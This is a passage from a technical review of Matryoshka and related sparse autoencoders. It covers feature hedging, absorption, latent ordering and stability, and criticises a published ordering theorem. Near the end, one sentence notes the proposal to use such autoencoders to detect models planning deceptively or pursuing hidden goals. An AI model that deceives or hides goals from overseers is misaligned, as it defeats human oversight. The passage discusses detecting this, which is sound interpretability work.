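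The distortion is smaller when the child is rarer. If the child accompanies a fraction q of the parent's appearances, the best angle satisfies tan 2θ = 2q/(1 − q). With q = 0.2, the entry has 0.24 times as much of c as of p. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data with this proportion and found a ratio of about a quarter.

The best one-entry dictionary, 0.85p + 0.53c, is also not part of any perfect two-entry dictionary. The pairs {p, c} and {p, p + c} both have no error, but neither contains that mixture. If the mixture is kept as the first entry, the best second entry still leaves an average error of 0.05. This is because the remainders of p and p + c point in opposite directions after the first latent has fired, and a non-negative activation can supply only one of them. Dictionaries can therefore have the same conflict between good short codes and good long ones as the sources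 that are not successively refinable.

Training both prefix lengths together can only find a compromise. With equal weights on the two prefix losses and no sparsity penalty, the best pair is 0.79p + 0.62c followed by 0.62p − 0.79c. Its losses sum to 0.22, compared with 0.50 for p and c, and both pairs average 1.5 active latents. The first latent now contains even more of the child, and the second fires only when the parent appears without the child. If the child is present in a fifth of cases, the longer prefix instead lowers the ratio of c to p in the first latent from 0.24 to 0.12. Nesting can therefore reduce or increase hedging, depending on how common the child is.

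Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. In further tests with one latent, Chanin and colleagues used a second feature that could occur alone but was twice as likely when the first was present. The latent again included some of the second feature, unless the sparsity penalty was strong. When the second feature was half as likely when the first was present, the latent included a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty made no difference. An SAE with two latents recovered both features in each case.

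To measure hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent's entry included part of a missing feature's direction, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature. They measured how far the old entries moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. As a control, they trained a copy of the original SAE on the same extra text. Hedging was far more severe in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present with 65,536.

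In one case, a new latent responded to the code that links a style sheet to a web page. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files. This old latent had apparently included part of the style sheet case, which is the most common use of "rel".

The first prefix in the main Gemma-2-2B experiment has 2,048 latents, within the range where ordinary SAEs hedge most. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. A Matryoshka SAE contains both narrow and wide dictionaries, so Chanin and colleagues describe it as accepting more hedging in exchange for less absorption.

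### Balancing the two problems

Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder, so the latent fires more strongly when the child is present. Absorption subtracts it, so the latent fires less. Chanin and colleagues propose giving the shorter prefixes smaller weights so that the two effects roughly cancel.

They tried this on artificial data with one parent and three equally common children. An ordinary SAE absorbed the children. When the first latent was trained only on the shortest prefix's loss, it hedged. With a weight of 0.25 on that loss, the SAE was almost perfect. They started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that a balanced loss preserves a good dictionary, but doesn't show that training would find one.

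When the children differ in frequency, no single weight works exactly for all of them. With children present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's appearances, the best weight was about 0.17. At that weight, the parent latent still included a little of the most common child and had partly lost the rarest.

On Gemma-2-2B, they used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. They gave the full dictionary a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant factor for each smaller prefix, training ten SAEs per factor. A factor of about 0.75, which gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, did better than both equal weights and an ordinary SAE on feature splitting, probing with a single latent and the class-removal test, and absorption stayed low.

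However, the gender-removal test gave higher scores with larger factors, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why it disagreed with the similar class-removal test. In the earlier ablation by Bussmann and colleagues, size-based weights also lowered the gender-removal score. Their prefixes roughly double in length, so these weights resemble a factor of 0.5. A mild reduction in the early weights seems worthwhile, but the best amount depends on what the SAE is for.

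### Choosing latents one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the SAE selects its latents, using matching pursuit, an older algorithm for sparse codes. The encoder picks the dictionary entry that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. Given the input p + c and a dictionary containing p and c, it could pick p first and then find c in the remainder.

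One test used a tree of 20 artificial features in which parents and children were perpendicular but siblings could be similar. Standard SAEs absorbed the parents. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children separate but made siblings point away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both relationships unless the siblings were very similar.

Hedging may explain the problem with the sibling latents. If a parent latent contains the average of its three children's features, each child latent has to add its own feature and remove the other two. If the three features are perpendicular, the child latents' dictionary entries have a pairwise cosine similarity of −0.5.

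On four vision models, the matching-pursuit SAE also reconstructed activations better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. But the two-feature example showed that an SAE can reconstruct well and still have absorption, and matching pursuit does not rule out absorption either. If the dictionary contains "p + c", the algorithm picks it immediately because it is the best match, which saves a step.

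Later tests on other data were less favourable. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with about 24,000 latents on the language model GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, but it was worse than an ordinary SAE on absorption and splitting, and its latents were harder to interpret.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer an explanation based on a much larger artificial dataset. It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features are arranged in trees four levels deep, with other correlations added. Because there are far more features than dimensions, the feature directions must overlap, and the matching-pursuit SAE used these accidental overlaps to improve its reconstruction without learning the true features. Costa and colleagues had presented their method as a way to study representations with a particular structure,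 not as a better SAE in general.

On the same benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs scored best at matching the true directions and firing on the right inputs, despite poor reconstruction. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, so the conditions for hedging were present, but nesting still helped overall. However, the data were designed to contain a lot of hierarchy, which favours a method built to handle it.

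### Building the tree into the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE does not record which latents are parents of which. Researchers usually infer parents from activations, treating one latent as another's parent if it is active nearly every time the other is. Cao and colleagues show that this rule can identify the wrong parent. A latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", appeared to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fired weakly on those words. Another latent, with no clear meaning, fired on a fifth of all tokens and so appeared to be the parent of almost any other latent.

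As a second condition, they require the entries of both latents to point towards the child's concept, whose direction they find with a linear classifier. Their Tree SAE assigns each child latent to a parent and lets it fire only when the parent does. It adds a reconstruction loss at each level of the tree, as a Matryoshka SAE does, and periodically moves inactive children to parents that need more children.

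On GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE matched the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed activations better. Far more of its parent–child pairs met both conditions, though partly because Cao and colleagues designed the method to satisfy them. The firing rule requires a parent to fire whenever its child does, but does not set how strongly. In *A is for Absorption*, some parents fired at a small fraction of their normal strength, a partial absorption that the original metric does not count. The rigid tree also leaves more latents that never fire than other SAEs have.

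Zhao and colleagues' SAE++, for models that process both images and text, uses two SAEs instead of prefixes and trains them together with a combined loss. The first learns a dictionary from the activations. The second takes that dictionary's entries as its inputs and groups related ones, so that "truck" and "jeep" might both belong to "vehicle". In a test on one model, the groups were less coherent when the researchers limited how far the two SAEs could influence each other's training, or when they clustered the entries afterwards instead of using a second SAE.

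They argue against Matryoshka SAEs partly because an early mistake affects every later prefix. In a simplified linear model, they compare each prefix with the set of directions it should represent. An entry perpendicular to all of these directions adds at least 2 to the mismatch of every prefix that contains it. With five prefixes, such an entry adds at least 10 to the total mismatch if it is in the first group and at least 2 if it is in the last.

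This shows that early mistakes count repeatedly, but not that Matryoshka SAEs make more of them. When Zhao and colleagues correct for the repetition, each mistake counts as 2 in a Matryoshka SAE and at most 2 in SAE++, so SAE++'s advantage depends on assuming that it makes no more mistakes. Repetition could even help, because a useless early entry also receives gradients from all five reconstruction losses. It would not help with hedging, where the mixed entry lowers the short prefix's loss.

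In their experiments on three models and four image collections, SAE++ had more coherent groups than the Matryoshka SAE in all 12 combinations. Its average score was higher by 0.005 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 means all latents in a group respond to the same kinds of image. But they acknowledge that this measure does not penalise duplicates. For one model, the median score on two of the collections was 1.000, which seems more likely to reflect groups of near-copies than groups of related concepts such as trucks and jeeps.

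Their steering test is more informative. They increased the activations of a group of latents and checked whether the model mentioned the corresponding concept when describing a picture. It did so in 71% of cases with SAE++ groups and 41% with matched Matryoshka groups. The best single latent from SAE++ reached 60%, so most of the 30-point lead came from better individual latents, and grouping them added the other 11 points.

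## What a feature's position tells someone reading a model

When a researcher studies a language model with a Matryoshka SAE, the numbering of the latents comes from training the SAE. The model itself may have no such order, so a low number doesn't necessarily mean that a latent represents a general concept.

### Order in the model and order in the tool

Prefix losses shape the weights of a network that produces truncatable embeddings. If the first 64 numbers of its vectors are enough to find the right document, that is a fact about the network, and anyone can check it by truncating the vectors. Researchers train a Matryoshka SAE, by contrast, on activations from a model that is already trained, so the prefix losses order the SAE's dictionary without changing the model.

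The tool's order can carry information about the model even though the model does not use that order. The same is true of PCA, which would put first the direction along which the activations vary most. An SAE's order also depends on the activations, as well as on the prefix lengths and the model's input text. If researchers trained one SAE on a model's activations from program code and another on the same model's activations from children's stories, a latent for opening brackets might come early in the first and late in the second.

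One model can involve both kinds of order. Training ordered the feed-forward units of Gemma 3n. A Matryoshka SAE fitted to Gemma 3n would order its own features separately, and nothing would make the two orders match.

Papers tend to describe embeddings and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the same words. For example, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states that prefix losses make an embedding's early coordinates broad and its later ones specific, then presents Matryoshka SAEs as an adaptation of the same idea. The earlier sections showed that the evidence for that description is weak even for embeddings.

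### Early latents fire more often

The reconstruction loss gives a rough idea of which latents should come first. Suppose that the dictionary entries are perpendicular and each latent supplies the right amount of its direction. Removing a latent then raises the average squared error by

(share of tokens on which it fires) × (its average squared activation when it fires).

A latent that fires on 10% of tokens with an activation of 1 scores 0.1 (0.10 × 1²). One that fires on 1% of tokens with an activation of 5 scores 0.25 (0.01 × 5²), so it should come earlier even though it is ten times rarer. The formula includes how often and how strongly a latent fires, but not how general it is.

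Measured frequencies do fall with position. Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and counted how many latents in each prefix were active on an average token. The last column below shows the number of active latents in each block divided by the block's size.

| Latents | Active on an average token | Tokens on which an average latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2,304 | 22 | 0.95% |
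| 2,305–4,608 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 4,609–9,216 | 2 | 0.04% |
| 9,217–18,432 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 18,433–36,864 | 3 | 0.02% |

The first 6% of the latents account for about 69% of all firings. An average latent in the first block fires roughly 60 times as often as one in the last.

Bussmann and colleagues attribute the higher rates to early latents taking part in several reconstruction losses. That is probably half of the explanation. The other half is that a short prefix has few latents, so it can remove more error with latents that apply to many tokens.

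Some people who train these SAEs already treat early position as a sign of frequency. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which releases SAEs for three Gemma models, explains that their inner prefixes are narrower than those in the original work so that the most frequent features are easier to study.

Within one branch of a taxonomy, an order by frequency looks the same as an order by generality. A dictionary sorted purely by frequency would put "punctuation" before "comma", so finding broad concepts before narrower ones in the same branch is not enough to show that features are ordered by generality.

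### Latents and the tree of life

The most direct test used photographs of organisms from iNaturalist, a collection that classifies every picture by biological taxonomy. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a Matryoshka SAE on embeddings of these pictures, with prefixes of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the data.

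For each latent, the researchers took the 16 images that activated it most. For each pair of these images, they found the smallest taxonomic group containing both, then averaged the depths of these groups. A depth of 1 means two images share only a kingdom, 2 a phylum, 3 a class, 4 an order and 5 a family. They also gave each latent a monosemanticity score, which is higher when a separate vision model produces similar representations of the images that activate it.

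| Level | Latents | Average depth | Average monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–3 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4–16 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 17–69 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 70–359 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 360–1,536 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

The paper concludes that depth is correlated with level and that the dictionary's hierarchy can be aligned with the human one. Later latents generally respond to narrower groups, but average depth falls from level 0 to level 1 and is flat from level 2 to level 3. The level 0 average also comes from only three latents.

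The absolute depths fit the taxonomy poorly. If the first three latents stood for the three kingdoms, their depth should be close to 1. Their depth is actually 3.33, which means the images that most strongly activate them typically belong to the same class, such as birds, and sometimes to the same order.

The measure may be partly responsible. A latent for all animals might fire most strongly on one kind of animal, so its top 16 images would make it look much narrower than it is. Sampling images from the whole range of a latent's activations would avoid this problem and might show a clearer hierarchy than the published numbers do.

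The larger problem is that the test doesn't control for frequency. If early latents fire on more pictures, those pictures will tend to be more varied, which would lower both the depth and the monosemanticity score. A simple control would be to train an ordinary SAE on the same embeddings, sort its latents by how often they fire, and cut the list into blocks of 3, 13, 53, 290 and 1,177. If these blocks had the same average depths as the Matryoshka SAE's blocks, a latent's position would give no information about its generality beyond what its firing rate already gives. A second check would be to compare early and late latents with equal firing rates.

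### Gemma Scope 2

The largest public set of SAEs with a Matryoshka order is Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. When it announced the release, Google DeepMind (2025) said that Matryoshka training helps the SAEs detect more useful concepts, but the technical report, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem.

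McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that fire very often, which limits how general any latent can be. An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. A property that holds for 20% of tokens therefore can't have a latent that fires whenever it is present. The broadest properties must be split among several latents or be missing, so the first latents in these dictionaries can't be the most general features of the text.

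The report also describes using the order to initialise SAEs that span several layers. McDougall and colleagues tried taking a prefix of latents from each single-layer SAE, but the prefixes were redundant because latents chosen at different layers often represented more or less the same concept. They solved this by skipping any latent that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer. The redundancy is weak evidence that position is not arbitrary, since some of the same concepts appeared near the front of separately trained dictionaries. It doesn't show whether those concepts were general or merely common.

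Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested the order of latents in Gemma Scope 2 as a side question. They asked Gemma 3 27B to rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and recorded which latents were active just before the model gave each rating. If low-numbered latents are more universal, the four criteria should share more of them. They divided the 16,384 latents into five equal bins by position. Within each bin, they took the latents active for either of two criteria and measured the share that were active for both.

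The overlap was highest in the first bin and lowest in the second, then rose and fell again. For comparison, Haldar and colleagues ran the test on Qwen 3.5, whose SAEs had no Matryoshka training, and the overlap there tended to rise with position. With only five bins, even Qwen's rank correlation of 0.60 is not statistically significant. They conclude that the trends offer little evidence for the expected order.

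This test is weak evidence either way. Haldar and colleagues note that Gemma Scope 2 does not report where its prefixes end, so one bin may include several levels. If the prefixes had the same proportions as in the main experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, they would end at latents 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and 16,384. The first bin, which ends at about 3,277, would then contain two whole levels and most of a third, while the last two bins would both lie inside the final level. The test did find a difference between the first bin and the others, but it could show little more than that.

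The overlap also doesn't measure generality, because a latent that detects something as narrow as a request for a number from 1 to 5 would be active for all four criteria. Only 132 to 152 latents were ever active for a given criterion, so each bin contained about 30 on average. The result is best read as a failure to find a clear trend with a crude measure.

### Do general latents stay on?

A latent that stands for a general concept should fire on every special case of it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* on 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to sentences of the form "This is a shovel." They recorded which latents were active on the noun, mainly using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the 270-million-parameter model.

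Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents that were active for the bare noun, and the share grew with each adjective. Absorption may contribute, but Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because SAEs trained with and without a Matryoshka loss showed broadly the same trends. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the model, usually on the noun itself, so some of the information may have been present but no longer visible at the layer they examined.

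Some losses are correct, because adding "yellow" also changes the word before the noun, and a latent for "noun directly after an article" should then switch off. But the losses are so large that a reader can't assume a latent active on a bare noun represents the whole category, whatever its position in the dictionary. Plotting the losses against position would show whether early latents are at least more dependable than late ones.

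### Whether a second run gives the same order

An order is of little use to a reader if retraining the SAE scrambles it. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to compare dictionaries from different runs. Both begin by pairing each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize the pairs' total similarity.

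Stability is the average cosine similarity of the pairs. Orderedness is the rank correlation between the positions of paired entries. For K entries, where d is the difference in position within a pair, it equals

1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1)).

With four entries, swapping the first two between runs gives an orderedness of 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, while swapping the first and last gives 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. A second run that learned exactly the same entries in random order would have a stability of 1 but an orderedness near 0.

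Wang and colleagues apply full-prefix training to an SAE, so that latents within a block are no longer interchangeable, and call the result an ordered SAE. They first tested it on artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions. Five features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. The features had no hierarchy, and their true order was their order of frequency. The table gives averages over ten runs.

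| Type of SAE | Stability between runs | Stability against true features | Orderedness against true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka, fixed lengths | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka, random lengths | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The ordered SAE is clearly the best here. Its two stability figures are also consistent with each other, since we would expect roughly 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.66 if each run made independent errors. The other stabilities are lower than they look, because even the best match for a vector among 100 random ones in 80 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.28.

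The Matryoshka SAEs' orderedness of 0.12 is too low to be explained by interchangeable latents within blocks. If an SAE put every feature in the right block but shuffled the features inside each one, its expected orderedness would be about 1 minus the sum of the cubes of the blocks' shares of the dictionary. That gives 0.96 for five equal blocks, and 0.83 for blocks in the proportions that Bussmann and colleagues used. So either many features were in the wrong block, or the dictionary entries matched the true features too poorly for their positions to mean much.

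The version with random lengths scored only 0.05, even though random lengths spread the loss across many cut-offs over many steps, much as nested dropout does. Details of the optimisation, such as unit sweeping, may therefore matter as much as the loss. The published table also lists a standard deviation of 0.673 for the fixed-length score of 0.12, at least five times as large as for any other method. If that is not a misprint, the ten runs varied from nearly the right order to nearly the reverse.

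A second experiment on artificial data, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, was less favourable to the ordered SAE. Wang and colleagues set the training weights to match how unevenly the features occurred, which nobody would know for a real model. When the features were about equally common, the ordered SAE had an orderedness of about 0.5 and a stability of about 0.9. Ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs were about as stable, and the ordered SAE had a higher reconstruction error than the ordinary one.

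Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with nine random seeds for each method. The ordered SAEs reached an average orderedness of almost 0.8. The fixed-length Matryoshka SAEs scored close to zero within their first 128 latents, which form a single block, and around 0.5 over longer prefixes. The ordered SAEs' early latents were very stable, but stability dropped sharply in later latents, and over the whole dictionary it was lower than for either Matryoshka version.

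Even an orderedness of 0.8 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) shift of about 750 places between runs when there are 4,096 latents. A reader could expect a latent near the front in one run to be near the front in another, but not to have exactly the same position.

Experiments on the smaller model Pythia-70M suggest why the late latents are unstable. When Wang and colleagues trained two ordered SAEs from the same random starting weights but on different text, orderedness was close to 1 and stability was 0.8 over the full dictionary. They suspect that late latents barely move from their starting weights, and comparisons with those weights support this. Much of the agreement between the two SAEs therefore comes from their shared starting weights, and late latents would differ between seeds because training barely changes them. With different seeds, changing the text also lowered both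 measures by about 0.1 to 0.2, as we should expect if the order partly reflects how often features occur in the training text.

Gemma Scope 2 includes versions of some of its SAEs trained with extra random seeds, so researchers could measure the stability and orderedness of a widely used Matryoshka dictionary without training any SAEs themselves.

### What the ordering theorem gets wrong

Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem that nested dropout recovers the true dictionary exactly, ordered from the most frequent feature to the least. It assumes that each input is a sum of at most m true features with non-negative activations, and that any 2m feature directions are linearly independent. Their introduction describes the Matryoshka order as one of abstraction, with "punctuation mark" above "comma". Even if the theorem held, it would establish an order by frequency, not abstraction.

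The theorem is false as stated. It relies on a lemma that any solution with the lowest nested dropout loss also has the lowest error at full length. The equivalent lemma holds for linear autoencoders because one code is best at every length, but a sparse dictionary with that property may not exist.

For a counterexample, let each input be either (1, 0) or (0.8, 0.6), equally often, with one active latent per input and cut-offs of 1 and 2 equally likely. To reconstruct both inputs perfectly, the dictionary must contain both vectors. The first latent alone then misses half of the inputs completely, so the average error is 0.5 at cut-off 1 and 0 at cut-off 2, and the loss is 0.25. If the first latent instead points halfway between the two inputs, at about (0.95, 0.32), and fires on both, the error is 0.1 at either cut-off, so the loss is 0.1. The best solution for nested dropout therefore leaves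 an error at full length and contains neither true feature. The same pressure towards mixtures causes feature hedging.

The mistake is in the proof of the lemma. The proof assumes that some error remains at full length, then tilts the last dictionary entry to reduce it. This works only if the remaining error is related to the last latent's activations, and the proof's only basis for that relation is that both are nonzero. At an optimum, training has already removed any error that a tilt could remove. The proof also claims that deleting a last latent that never fires, as in the counterexample, would lower the loss, but deleting an unused latent leaves the loss unchanged.

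The proof's final step has a separate gap. After recovering the true features in some order, the proof assumes they are ordered by frequency because the theorem numbered them that way, but the loss doesn't depend on that numbering. If the features are perpendicular, the loss favours putting first those with the largest product of frequency and average squared activation, as in the formula above. This product gave the same order as frequency in the first artificial dataset, where all features had the same distribution of activations, but the two orders may differ in a language model.

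This means that ordered SAEs have no guarantee like the one for linear autoencoders, and that an early latent may be a mixture even when training goes perfectly. It doesn't undermine the measurements on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M.

### What position can support

A latent in the first block of a Matryoshka SAE probably fires often, strongly or both on the kind of text used in training. In an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, the order within a block has no meaning, so latent 5 does not rank above latent 1,500 if the first block contains 2,048 latents. In an ordered SAE, a latent near the front is also likely to have a similar counterpart near the front in another run. But the firing rate is easy to measure directly, and position may add very little once the rate is known.

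Other conclusions about a latent need separate tests. To test whether it stands for a general concept, a researcher can check whether it fires across all the subcategories and compare it with latents that fire equally often. To test whether the model uses it, they can set it to zero and see whether the output changes, as researchers did in the first-letter experiments on absorption. A latent can remove a lot of reconstruction error without affecting the model's answer on a given task.

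Automatic descriptions cannot replace these tests. Haldar and colleagues found 140 latents in Gemma 3 that fired at different rates on summaries experts had rated well and summaries they had rated badly. Classifiers that used only such latents agreed with the experts better than the model's own scores did in seven of eight comparisons across two models. The published descriptions of the Gemma latents were mostly about numbers, code and other unrelated topics, so a reader choosing latents by their descriptions would have missed most of them.

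### Rare features that matter

Reading only the early latents would save effort but leave out most rare features. By the formula above, a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 with an activation of 10 contributes 0.001 to the reconstruction. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens with an activation of 1 contributes 0.01, so it comes first. McDougall and colleagues suggest using their SAEs to check whether models plan deceptively or pursue hidden goals, but signs of such behaviour might appear on very few tokens of ordinary text.

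A rare feature might also be missing from the dictionary. Wang and colleagues point out that squared error can be low even when an SAE reconstructs rare features badly. Suppose two features are equally strong when they appear, but one appears on half of all inputs and the other on one input in 200. Ignoring the second causes only about 1% of the squared error that ignoring both would. They propose averaging the relative error of each feature instead, which would give 50% here. In their artificial data, this measure tracked stability much better than squared error did. It requires knowing the true features, so researchers cannot yet use it on a language model.

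Wang and colleagues also estimated how much a small dictionary leaves out by adding single latents from an SAE with 65,536 latents to an SAE of the same type with 4,096. The added latent improved the reconstruction in 74% of cases for BatchTopK SAEs, 53% for random-length Matryoshka SAEs and 34% for ordered SAEs. An improvement suggests that the latent represented something new. Wang and colleagues take the 34% to mean that small ordered dictionaries are more complete. It could equally mean that the large ordered dictionary contains many redundant latents, since 65% of those tested made the reconstruction worse. On either reading, at least a third of the latents in the large dictionaries captured something the small ones had missed.

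In McDougall and colleagues' automated tests, latents that fired less often were slightly easier to explain than frequent ones.

It makes more sense to choose latents by their behavior on the prompts of interest than by their position in the dictionary. A feature that is rare in general text may be active throughout the conversation a researcher wants to understand. Checking all the active latents on a few important tokens is also manageable, because in the dictionary of 36,864 latents an average token activates only 32, about 10 of them outside the first prefix.
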